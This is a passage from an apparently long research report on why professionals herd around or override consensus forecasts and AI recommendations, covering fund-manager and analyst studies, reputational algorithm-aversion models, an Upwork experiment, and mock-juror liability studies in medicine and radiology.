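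Laster and colleagues tested the publicity model on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations, whose employers use the forecasts for planning, tended to stay closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who must attract their own clients, tended to make the outlying forecasts. This pattern fits the model, but Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect because independents may also use different methods or have different information.

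### Jobs at risk from a conspicuous mistake

The same ten forecasters would behave very differently if their employers penalized anyone who was wrong while most others were right, but did not punish shared mistakes. The first dissenter would then have a 40% chance of winning the whole prize and a 60% chance of being penalized. She would gain by dissenting only if the penalty were worth less than about 57% of the prize. With no prize, she would follow the others even if private evidence made her 90% sure they were wrong, because following would avoid the remaining 10% chance of a penalty.

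Young mutual fund managers face incentives of this sort. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 people who managed American stock funds at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he lost his fund and did not move to a larger one, which happened to 15.5% of managers a year. Returns ten percentage points below average raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 for one ten years younger.

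Chevalier and Ellison then compared managers with similar returns but different portfolios. They measured how far each manager's mix of industries was from the average for similar funds. If a 35-year-old's mix was unusual by one standard deviation, his chance of termination rose by 4.5 percentage points when he trailed the market and by 2 points when he beat it, although the second estimate could be due to chance. For a 45-year-old, the increases were 2.7 and 0.4 points. An unusual mix thus raised the risk of termination most for young managers who trailed the market, and there is no sign that it lowered the risk for those who beat it.

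The managers' choices fitted these incentives. A manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm. Young managers also stayed closer to the usual levels of risk.

Fund companies may have reasons other than reputation for firing an unconventional manager. A company that sells a "growth" fund has promised customers a style of investing, and they may object if the manager departs from it. Chevalier and Ellison cite Jeff Vinik, who left Fidelity in 1996 after the press criticised his heavy bets, first on technology stocks and then on cash and bonds. His fund, Magellan, had beaten 80% of growth funds in 1995.

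Stock analysts face similar pressure early in their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, after controlling for accuracy, over bold ones. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

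Staying close to the consensus is weak evidence of herding by itself, because a beginner with less information should give the consensus more weight even when forecasting honestly. The job losses are stronger evidence, since they show that beginners had a reason to conform besides accuracy. Hong and colleagues' result is also compatible with the overshooting test, because analysts as a group may exaggerate while the least experienced exaggerate less or not at all.

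CFA Institute (2019) summarises a study of mutual funds in which the tenth of funds most inclined to follow other institutions' trades earned 2.28% a year less than the tenth most inclined to trade against them. The gap fits theories in which skilled managers trust their own information and weaker ones imitate others. A weak manager still may not do better by dissenting, since he may have no good information to act on.

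### Do young experts exaggerate?

Prendergast and Stole's well-known theory, in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), predicts that young managers will be bold. In their model, managers privately know how good their information is. Suppose everyone expects a project to earn 100, and two managers each receive evidence pointing to 120. If both report honestly, the manager with excellent information raises her estimate to 116, and the manager with poor information raises hers only to 104. Evaluators who cannot check the outcome will read a large change as a sign of good information, so the second manager is tempted to exaggerate.

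The incentive reverses later in a career. A manager who repeatedly decides the same question may stick to her old position despite good new evidence, because a sharp change would suggest that her earlier information was poor.

Among fund managers and stock analysts, by contrast, it was the young who conformed. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that young managers don't yet know how able they are and find out at the same time as their employers. If so, they have more reason to conform than to stand out, as in the previous section's models. Evaluators in these professions also see the results, so a young manager can't pass as talented for long by making bold investments that lose money.

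Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that older and more established economists in one survey also made more radical forecasts, and that their accuracy declined as a result. His data covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models in *Business Week*'s annual survey from 1971 to 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). With every ten years of experience, forecasts of economic growth moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, a sizeable shift when growth is often only 2% or 3%.

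The shift may have come from a change in incentives rather than from age. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names changed a lot. Founders have no boss to fire them and gain directly from publicity.

Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's analysis with another survey and contradicted the result. Stark argues that a difference in survey method can account for both findings. The survey Stark used is anonymous, as Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, whereas *Business Week* printed forecasters' names. A radical forecast can't attract clients if nobody knows who made it. Anonymity could plausibly explain the conflict, but two surveys are too few to confirm it.

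### From forecasts to AI advice

Age matters in these studies mostly because of the circumstances that tend to come with it. A young fund manager has an employer who knows little about his ability and can easily replace him. A junior radiologist may be in the same position, which would give her similar reasons to avoid being the only person who disagreed with the software. A senior radiologist who sells second opinions is closer to the economist with her own firm. If her clients have already seen the AI's answer, repeating it offers them little, so she has a reason to look for something it missed.

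The rewards in most hospitals and courts also look more like the fund manager's than the contestant's. A conspicuous mistake may lead to a lawsuit or a complaint, but being the only one to catch an error seldom earns a prize. Where such prizes exist, as they may among investors who all use the same AI tool, an accurate tool makes dissent less attractive. If its advice is right 95% of the time and ten people compete, a lone dissenter can expect 5% of the prize on average, while each person can expect 9.5% if all ten follow the tool. A lone dissenter can expect more than a follower only with 20 or more competitors. In a field of 200, about ten would contradict the tool even if all 200 thought it was right.

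A contest also works only if people find out who was right, preferably soon. Economists wait about a year for the growth figure, and every forecast, bold or conventional, can be checked against it. Medical outcomes are slower to emerge and less complete. As with the brain bleed in the first section, people may notice a failed override but not a successful one. Even a professional who is usually right when she disagrees with the AI could therefore get a reputation for being wrong.

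The forecasting studies fit AI advice best when the AI gives a number and the professional can adjust it. Suppose software predicts that an operation will take 90 minutes and the surgeon books 120. The hospital soon learns the actual time, and after a few hundred operations it could run the overshooting test with the software's prediction in place of the consensus. If surgeons' adjustments were usually too small, they would be deferring too much, and if the adjustments were usually too large, they would be contradicting the software too strongly. The hospital would still have to find out whether they did so to protect themselves, to look skilled or because they misjudged the software. It could not run this test on a recommendation about whether to operate, because the surgeon can only accept or reject it. The hospital also rarely learns how the patient would have fared under the other choice.

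## When does overriding an AI make a professional look skilled?

Overriding an AI makes a professional look skilled when evaluators think that skilled people see what the AI misses. If professionals also know how good they are, the weaker ones have a reason to override recommendations they should follow, because following them would reveal their lower ability. The most direct evidence for this behavior, called anti-herding, comes from a 2025 field experiment in which hired workers followed an AI less, and made more mistakes, when a recruiter could see how often they relied on it.

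### Why the unskilled cannot simply follow

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to take advice from algorithms, even accurate ones. Psychologists usually attribute it to bias or discomfort. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows that fully rational workers would behave the same way if they wanted to impress a manager.

In the model, a worker makes a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether her company will run short of cash next quarter. Half of all workers are skilled, and each worker knows whether she is, but her manager doesn't. She has a private signal, and both she and the manager see an algorithm's forecast before she makes her own. Once the outcome is known, the manager revises his opinion of her, and she cares only about that opinion. Skilled workers' signals are right more often than the algorithm, unskilled workers' signals are right less often, and the errors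 in both are unrelated to the algorithm's. In Weitzner's numerical example, the signals are right 55% of the time for unskilled workers and 62% for skilled ones, and the algorithm is right 60% of the time.

Without the algorithm, reputation does no harm. The manager puts the chance that a worker is skilled at 0.53 after a correct forecast and 0.46 after a wrong one. Every worker therefore reports her signal, which is also what the company wants.

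Once the algorithm is available, the company would like skilled workers to keep using their own signals and unskilled workers to copy the algorithm. Forecasts would then be right 61% of the time on average. But only skilled workers would override the algorithm, so an override would prove skill even if it was wrong. A worker who followed the algorithm would be rated at 0.38 if it was right and 0.28 if it was wrong. Any unskilled worker could raise her rating to 1 by contradicting the algorithm, even when her own signal agreed with it, so the efficient arrangement cannot last.

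Unskilled workers won't always follow their own signals either. If they did, overriding the algorithm would not in itself make a worker look skilled, and the manager would judge workers only on accuracy. An unskilled worker whose signal disagreed with the algorithm would then do better to follow the algorithm, which is more likely to be right.

Weitzner proves that exactly one outcome lets the manager learn about skill from correct forecasts. In that outcome, skilled workers always use their own signals, while unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm sometimes follow it and sometimes override it. Let h, l and a be the accuracy of skilled workers, unskilled workers and the algorithm, and let g be the probability that an unskilled worker follows the algorithm when she disagrees with it. The manager's beliefs are then as follows.

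| What the worker does | Chance that she is skilled | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides and is right | h/(h + (1 − g)l) | 0.534 |
| Overrides and is wrong | (1 − h)/((1 − h) + (1 − g)(1 − l)) | 0.462 |
| Follows and is right | h/(h + l + g(1 − l)) | 0.527 |
| Follows and is wrong | (1 − h)/((1 − h) + (1 − l) + gl) | 0.453 |

An unskilled worker will sometimes override the algorithm and sometimes follow it only if both give her the same expected rating. When her signal disagrees with the algorithm, the chance that she is right is l(1 − a)/(l(1 − a) + a(1 − l)), or 45% in the example. Both responses then give her an expected rating of 0.494 when g is 0.0148. If she followed more often, overrides would become a stronger sign of skill, and she would want to override more.

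So the unskilled follow the algorithm only about 1.5% of the time when they disagree with it. Average accuracy is 58.5%, below the 60% the algorithm would achieve by itself and almost exactly what the same workers would have achieved without it.

The example is extreme because the three accuracies are very close together. The next table compares it with three cases where skill makes a bigger difference.

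| Accuracy of unskilled, AI and skilled | Unskilled follow when they disagree | Accuracy of workers with the AI | Accuracy if used efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 62% | 1.5% | 58.5% | 61% |
| 60%, 70%, 90% | 22% | 76.1% | 80% |
| 60%, 80%, 90% | 45% | 79.5% | 85% |
| 60%, 85%, 90% | 54% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

Unskilled workers follow a more accurate AI more often, because an override is then more likely to fail and a failed override lowers their rating. This seems to explain the whole result. Weitzner suggests a second reason, that skilled workers also disagree less with a more accurate AI, so overriding it becomes a weaker sign of skill. But the manager judges the worker after learning the correct answer, and none of the four formulas for his resulting belief about the worker's skill includes the AI's accuracy.

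In the last two rows, as in Weitzner's example, the company would get better forecasts from the AI alone. This can happen only if the workers' own signals are less accurate on average than the AI. Weitzner's formal statement of the result reverses this condition, but the proof has it right. The result fits evidence that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, though ordinary mistakes could produce the same pattern.

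Workers who override the AI to show that they are worth keeping may thus give the company a reason to replace them. Their overrides also make the AI less valuable to buy. In the third row, the AI raises accuracy by only about 4.5 percentage points, compared with ten if workers used it efficiently.

Letting the manager make the final decision after hearing the worker's view would not help, because an unskilled worker would still gain by sometimes claiming to disagree with the algorithm. The problem would also arise if workers could forecast any number instead of only yes or no. Weitzner expects that the distance between a worker's forecast and the algorithm's would then become the sign of skill. A surgeon who adjusts software's estimate of how long an operation will take, for example, could look more confident by making a larger adjustment.

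### What turns herding into anti-herding

Weitzner's workers and the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's herding model both want to look skilled, but the workers contradict the first opinion too often, while the managers repeat it. Two differences in the models' assumptions contribute to these opposite results.

Whether overriding an AI makes a professional look skilled depends partly on whether professionals know their own skill. If the workers in Weitzner's example didn't know theirs, a worker who disagreed with the algorithm would put her chance of being right at only 48%, because workers' signals are right 58.5% of the time on average. Following the algorithm would be better for her reputation and for the company. If everyone followed it, forecasts would be right 60% of the time. When workers know their skill, accuracy falls to 58.5% because many less skilled workers override the algorithm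 to imitate the few skilled workers who have good reason to.

In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) also found, using a model, that managers with no private information about their ability herd, while those with enough of it anti-herd. This may help explain why the young fund managers in the previous section conformed, since they were still finding out how good they were and had a much weaker idea of their ability than a surgeon with twenty years of results.

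The other difference is what evaluators think skilled people know. Weitzner's manager thinks skilled workers have better evidence than the algorithm and make errors unrelated to its errors. If the manager thought skilled workers always received the same signal as the algorithm, he would take an override as proof of low skill, as happened to the radiologist in the herding model. Workers would then have no reason to override, even if they knew their own skill.

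Employers sometimes also prefer someone who differs because an expert can be more valuable when she is the only able one. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, modelled a second expert in this position. She contradicts the first expert when being the only able one is valuable enough. Similarly, a company that already has an AI gains little by paying a person to repeat the AI's answers.

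Even when both of Weitzner's assumptions hold, anti-herding isn't inevitable. The model also allows outcomes in which everyone always follows the algorithm and the manager learns nothing about anyone. These outcomes last only if workers expect to get no credit for a rare override. Two offices with equally good staff and the same software could therefore override it at very different rates, depending on how staff expect a manager to interpret an override.

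### Refusing to ask for advice

A professional who wants to look skilled can also avoid the advice altogether. In a 2004 model by the economist Gilat Levy, decision makers who care about their reputations contradict other people's recommendations too often. Some of them don't consult advisers even when advice is free, because deciding alone lets them take full credit for being right.

Dai and Singh (2020), in *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, applied a related idea to doctors who can order a diagnostic test or use an AI tool. Each doctor knows how skilled she is, but the colleagues who refer patients to her don't, and they see only whether she used the test. She cares about both her patient and her reputation. The test is always accurate but burdens the patient.

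Suppose a skilled doctor would be right 95% of the time without a test and an unskilled one 70% of the time. If a wrong diagnosis costs the patient 100 and the test costs 4, testing is worth 1 to the skilled doctor's patient (5% of 100, minus 4) and 26 to the unskilled doctor's patient, so both doctors should order it. But if being thought skilled is worth 10 to a doctor, the skilled one will skip the test to show that she doesn't need it, while the unskilled one will still order it because skipping it would harm her patient too much. Colleagues can then tell the two apart, but the skilled doctor's patients are worse off.

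Overriding the AI signals skill only when reputation matters moderately. In the example, a doctor who valued a good reputation at less than 1 would always test. If it were worth more than 26, unskilled doctors would skip the test too, so skipping it would no longer be evidence of skill.

Some remedies can therefore backfire. Doctors who care more about their patients may skip more tests, because compassion stops unskilled doctors from imitating skilled ones, which makes skipping a test a clearer sign of skill. Dai and Singh find that raising doctors' fear of lawsuits can have a similar effect. In the example, unskilled doctors make six times as many wrong diagnoses as skilled ones, so the threat of a lawsuit over each error discourages them more from skipping the test.

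The model assumes a perfect test, but current AI tools are not perfect. Skipping a fallible tool deprives the patient of less, so a skilled doctor could be even more tempted to do it. Her refusal would also be harder to detect than a failed override, because the file would contain no recommendation that she had ignored.

### The Upwork experiment

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether hired workers rely less on an AI when an evaluator can see them relying on it. In July 2025, Almog recruited 450 people in the United States through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. All had experience of jobs such as labelling data, and one later withdrew.

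Each worker earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After choosing a category, she saw an AI's recommendation. If it differed from her answer, she could only keep hers or switch to the AI's. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images people found hard and occasionally miss ones that looked easy.

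The workers also had a reason to care about their reputations. Almog told them that 30% would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. The specialist had instructions to score each person only on how accurate she was likely to be in another session of the same task, again with the AI's help. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups, and each group knew what the specialist would see:

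- In the private group, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- In the public group, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In the public group with information, the specialist saw both figures, and workers learned that Almog had assured the specialist of all candidates' strong records on Upwork.

Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of all images in the private group and 26.2% in the two public groups combined. These totals include many images on which the AI already agreed with the worker. When it disagreed, workers switched 64% of the time in private and 56% in public. Final accuracy was 79.1% in private and 76.4% in public.

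Workers who knew that the specialist would see their reliance on the AI spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Their additional overrides were about as good as random ones. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's results, the simulated workers gained 20.4 percentage points from the AI's help, compared with 20.3 for the real workers in the public groups.

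All the workers had the same information about the images and the AI, so differences in evidence cannot explain the gap between the groups. The effect was similar for men and women, across education levels, and for new and experienced freelancers, and it persisted through all 50 images.

The result is in the direction Weitzner predicted, although the model assumes that some workers are more accurate alone than the AI. None were, so there were no skilled workers in Weitzner's sense for the others to imitate. Workers expected the specialist to think less of people who relied on the AI, and that was apparently enough to produce the result. The share of workers who did better than the AI when they had its help was 24.7% in the private group and 18.5% in the public groups.

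Almog had expected the reassurance about workers' records to reduce the effect. If switching looks bad because it suggests that a worker is weak, it should matter less to a specialist who already knows the worker is good. But switching fell by 4.6 percentage points with the reassurance and 4.0 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers often said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet those expectations by using the AI less. A good record on Upwork also doesn't show how well someone recognises blurred photographs, so the message may not have removed the relevant doubt.

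### What workers feared that following would reveal

After the task, Almog told workers that feedback on the job would appear on their public Upwork profiles, and that they could each choose one quality for it to emphasise. In the private group, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence in their own judgement. Workers in the public groups learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and 25.8% of them chose confidence, more than twice the private group's share.

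Almog concludes that workers feared heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The instructions probably contributed, however, because they reminded workers in the public groups that heavy use of AI might concern future employers. Independent support comes from a later questionnaire, which asked 283 of the workers which qualities they should signal to employers. Confidence came last in general but first for work with AI.

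At the start of the second job, before the questionnaire, Almog had 93 workers who had returned from the public groups act as the evaluator and score 20 real profiles showing accuracy and reliance on the AI. Each was more likely to be paired with someone she had scored highly, and earned more if that partner did well in the second job. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance clearly affected the scores that 70 of the evaluators gave, and 69 of those 70 penalised it.

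This penalty may be partly justified. Of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more answers right on her own. It is less clear whether that would make her more accurate next time, because she would have the AI's help again.

The scores also allow a rough check on whether workers benefited from relying less on the AI. In Almog's model, a worker whose reliance is private switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, here 85%. If an evaluator subtracts 0.36 for each switch, the best threshold falls to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure of her answer should then keep it, even though the AI is more likely to be right. By this standard, the best switches to give up are those where her confidence is close to the AI's accuracy.

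The workers seem to have avoided the wrong switches. They lost about 0.63 of a correct answer for each switch they avoided, while evaluators like themselves valued an avoided switch at only 0.36 of a correct answer. With those evaluators, their lower reliance would have gained them about 1.5 points on average, and their lower accuracy would have lost them 2.7. The workers didn't know these weights, and the specialist may have used others. But workers who tried to protect their image appear to have made themselves look worse, even to people who shared their dislike of reliance.

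### How observers rate people who use AI

People judged professionals more harshly for using computers long before current AI. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, ran three studies in which people judged doctors in short written cases. One tested whether people object to the computer or to any outside help. According to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), participants had less confidence in doctors who used the computer than in those who decided alone or consulted colleagues.

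The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that participants in the same research considered doctors who used the computer less capable but were also less likely to hold them responsible for bad outcomes. Which effect matters more to a doctor depends on whether she is seeking a promotion or facing a complaint.

Doctors judge their peers in a similar way. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, randomly gave 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the physician scored 5.93 when the description mentioned no AI, 4.99 when she used generative AI only to verify her decision, and 3.79 when she used it as her main aid in deciding. The clinicians still rated generative AI as useful for making accurate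 assessments, which suggests that they thought better of the technology than of a colleague who relied on it.

Forming her own view first therefore roughly halved the physician's penalty. Almog's workers also gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and evidently they still worried. Yang and colleagues used volunteers from a single health system, and another 123 people started the survey but didn't finish it, so the size of the penalty may differ elsewhere.

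Evaluators outside medicine may see reliance on AI as a sign of laziness as well as low ability. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work face a social penalty. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes their four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants. In one experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a human colleague or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those in either other group, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

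The penalty also disappeared under some conditions. In one experiment, 1,718 people chose between job candidates and could expect to earn more if they chose well. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. The penalty may therefore shrink or reverse as more managers use AI. In another experiment, participants judged AI users slightly better suited than others to a digital task that AI could clearly help with, such as sending personalised emails. Reif notes that participants were giving first impressions of strangers, and that an employee with a long record of hard work might suffer less.

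Using AI can also make professionals look less competent in technical work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, showed reviewers identical code and varied only the account of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports research in which using AI for practical tasks, including writing code, drew far less criticism than using it for social ones. The two findings are compatible, since the penalty for technical work can be smaller than the one for social tasks and still affect an engineer's career.

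These studies mostly measure the penalty for using AI at all. They don't show how evaluators judge a professional who consults an AI, disagrees with it and then follows or overrides its advice. A professional who loses standing just by consulting an AI might regain some of it by overriding the advice, or might use the AI in secret.

### When a failed override can lead to a lawsuit

The evidence for anti-herding comes from settings in which one mistake does little damage. Almog's workers risked a second job worth $20, and a single wrong answer lowered their accuracy by two percentage points. The specialist saw two summary figures and couldn't tell which mistakes came from overriding the AI. A jury, by contrast, may see a single injured patient and a record of what the AI advised, with little idea of how often the doctor usually follows the AI's advice.

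Almog argues that the experiment probably understates workers' concern for their image, because ordinary jobs have vaguer criteria and more varied tasks. That is plausible for an office job where the worst outcome is a poor review. But in medicine or criminal justice, higher stakes also bring more blame for harm, which can push people to follow the AI's recommendation.

The same professional may answer to both kinds of evaluator. A radiologist's manager may wonder what she contributes if she almost never overrides the AI, while a lawyer may later examine a single case in which she did. She could satisfy both by overriding the AI where a mistake would be harmless and following it where a mistake could ruin her. Her override rate would then seem reasonable to her manager, even though she deferred in the cases where her judgement mattered most.

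Weitzner's model assumes that a worker cares about outcomes only because they affect her reputation for skill. Under this assumption, a worker who is wrong can look more skilled if she overrode the AI than if she followed it. When unskilled workers are right 60% of the time, the AI 80% and skilled workers 90%, a worker who overrides the AI and is wrong has a 0.31 chance of being thought skilled, compared with 0.13 for one who follows it and is wrong. In terms of the blame threshold from the first section, D is smaller than F in this case.

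A lawsuit can be added to this case as an extra penalty for failed overrides. The penalty is best measured against what a worker would gain if the manager went from being sure she was unskilled to being sure she was skilled. When they disagree with the AI, unskilled workers are wrong 73% of the time and skilled workers 31%, so the penalty deters the unskilled first. Once it reaches about 0.87 times that gain, the unskilled can always follow the AI while the skilled still override it. This arrangement is efficient, and reputation alone could not sustain it. Above about 2.6 times the gain, the skilled follow as well, and nobody corrects the AI.

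## Are doctors blamed more for rejecting AI advice than for following it?

In most experiments, mock jurors blame a doctor more for harm when she rejected an AI's advice than when she followed it. The gap is widest when the AI's advice matches ordinary care, or when a radiologist dismisses a warning that proves right. It shrinks or disappears when the AI recommends unusual treatment. Even when the doctor followed mistaken AI advice, half or more of the mock jurors in some versions sided with the patient. Courts have decided very few real cases.

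### Ordinary and unusual doses

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first of these experiments, run in March 2020. In the scenario, a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. In half the versions the AI recommends the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, and in the other half it recommends 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The patient is harmed in every version.

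The sample of about 2,000 people was representative of US adults. Each person read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less blame. About a third of those who finished failed questions that checked whether they understood the case. The main analysis excluded them, leaving 1,356 people, but including them did not change the main results.

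When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.77 and doctors who rejected it scored 3.87. This 1.90-point gap overstates the penalty for overriding the AI, because the doctors who rejected the standard dose also gave five times the usual amount. The next table separates the two effects by comparing doctors who gave the same dose, in the original experiment and in a follow-up described below.

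| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In 2020, having the AI's support raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. Jurors thus considered both the AI's advice and ordinary practice, but gave more weight to the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues found no sign that jurors were split into two camps, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about ordinary practice. Ratings clustered around a single peak in every version, and 77% of participants rated both factors as at least moderately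 important.

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted its advice scored 5.09, and those who rejected it and gave the standard dose scored 4.55. Tobia and colleagues called this difference statistically significant but small, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up, describes the 2021 result differently, as "no meaningful difference" between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. The phrase is defensible, because the original team had decided in advance to treat any gap below half a standard deviation as equivalent, and the result met that standard. But it leaves out the direction of the gap, which matters to a doctor wondering which choice is safer. Jurors were somewhat kinder to the doctor who gave five times the usual dose on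 an AI's advice than to the doctor who ignored the AI and gave the usual dose.

The follow-up's data fit "no meaningful difference" better. In its US sample of 1,202 adults, the gap for unusual advice was 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, conclude that they replicated the original findings. The four versions ranked in the same order, but the benefit of having the AI's support fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. That drop is too large to be due to chance, although the two surveys also differed in how they recruited people and worded the question. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common in medicine, but the evidence moved in the opposite direction between 2020 and 2023.

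In the follow-up, Tacconelli and colleagues also examined what happens where experts have more influence than jurors. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent. To represent these experts, the researchers recruited doctors at four German university hospitals and asked them to imagine serving as the expert in a lawsuit. The researchers acknowledge that the 248 doctors in the analysis may have had less specialist and forensic experience than actual court-appointed experts.

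These doctors were more lenient than the US public in every version. They rated a colleague who accepted unusual advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice. (The paper prints the first rating as 60.07, an obvious slip for 6.07.) They gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the colleague who rejected standard advice. The AI's support mattered less to a sample of German adults, adding 0.30 points to their rating of the standard dose and 0.07 to their rating of the unusual one. The German raters most favorable to AI were therefore the people closest to those who decide real cases there.

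### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

The comparison is harsher in radiology, where the AI's warning may be right and on record. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published an experiment in 2025 in which 1,334 adults acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for the five versions of each case. In one version, the radiologist worked without AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some jurors also learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the percentage of jurors who sided with the patient by answering that the radiologist had not met her duty of care.

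| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When participants were not told the AI's error rates, disagreeing with the AI increased blame for the radiologist, but agreeing with it did little to reduce blame. Rejecting the AI's correct warning raised the share siding with the patient by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share fell by only 6.3 and 1.7 points, and neither fall was statistically significant. Making the same mistake as the AI therefore gave her little of the protection that the herding models predict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for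 radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein calling the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI an "AI penalty".

Some extra blame may be reasonable, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after an AI warning had a chance to look again that a radiologist without AI never had. The warning also makes it easier to believe that the bleed was visible, which may strengthen the hindsight bias that radiologists already face. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on this bias. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

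The two groups learned different error rates. In the version where the AI found the abnormality, jurors learned that its false discovery rate, the share of its warnings that are wrong, was 50%. In the version where the AI missed the abnormality, they learned that its false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong, was 1%.

An AI tool can be right on most scans even if half of its warnings are false. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans for bleeds, flags 100 and clears 900. If half of the flags are right and 1% of the all-clears are wrong, it catches 50 bleeds, misses nine and is right on 94% of all scans. A patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the radiologist ignored a tool with 94% accuracy, and the radiologist's lawyer could reply that half of the tool's warnings are false. Both would be correct, but only the second figure measures how reliable the tool's warnings are.

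Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning of its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This fits the fall from 72.9% to 48.8% in the bleed case, but it fits the other disclosure less well. Disclosing a 1% error rate makes an AI's all-clear sound almost perfect, yet it reduced the share blaming a radiologist who had agreed with the AI from 50% to 34%.

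A simpler explanation for both results is that jurors used each figure to judge how strong the radiologist's evidence was. A warning that is wrong half the time is easier to dismiss, and an all-clear that is right 99% of the time is easier to trust. If jurors reason this way, telling them that only 5% of an AI's warnings are false should make them harsher towards a radiologist who overrides one. The experiment did not test this.

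Disclosure also has opposite effects on the incentive to defer. It made dismissing an AI warning less risky for the radiologist, so she would have less reason to order a scan she thinks unnecessary. But it also made accepting a wrong all-clear less risky for her, so if she suspected a bleed that the AI had not flagged, she would find it safer not to report it.

For lung cancer, the disclosures lowered the share siding with the patient by about 6 and 7 percentage points. With about 136 people in each group, either difference could easily be due to chance. The patient in that case died after a delayed diagnosis, and the researchers suggest jurors may have responded to how severe the outcome and the disease seemed.

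### The comparison that is missing

The 72.9% and 50% figures come from different AI results, so they shouldn't be used together as the blame for overriding and the blame for following in the blame-threshold rule from the first section. The next table lists the four ways a radiologist could be wrong about a possible bleed.

| AI's result | Follows the AI and is wrong | Overrides the AI and is wrong |
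|---|---|---|
| Flags a bleed | Needless scans or treatment: not tested | Missed bleed: 72.9% |
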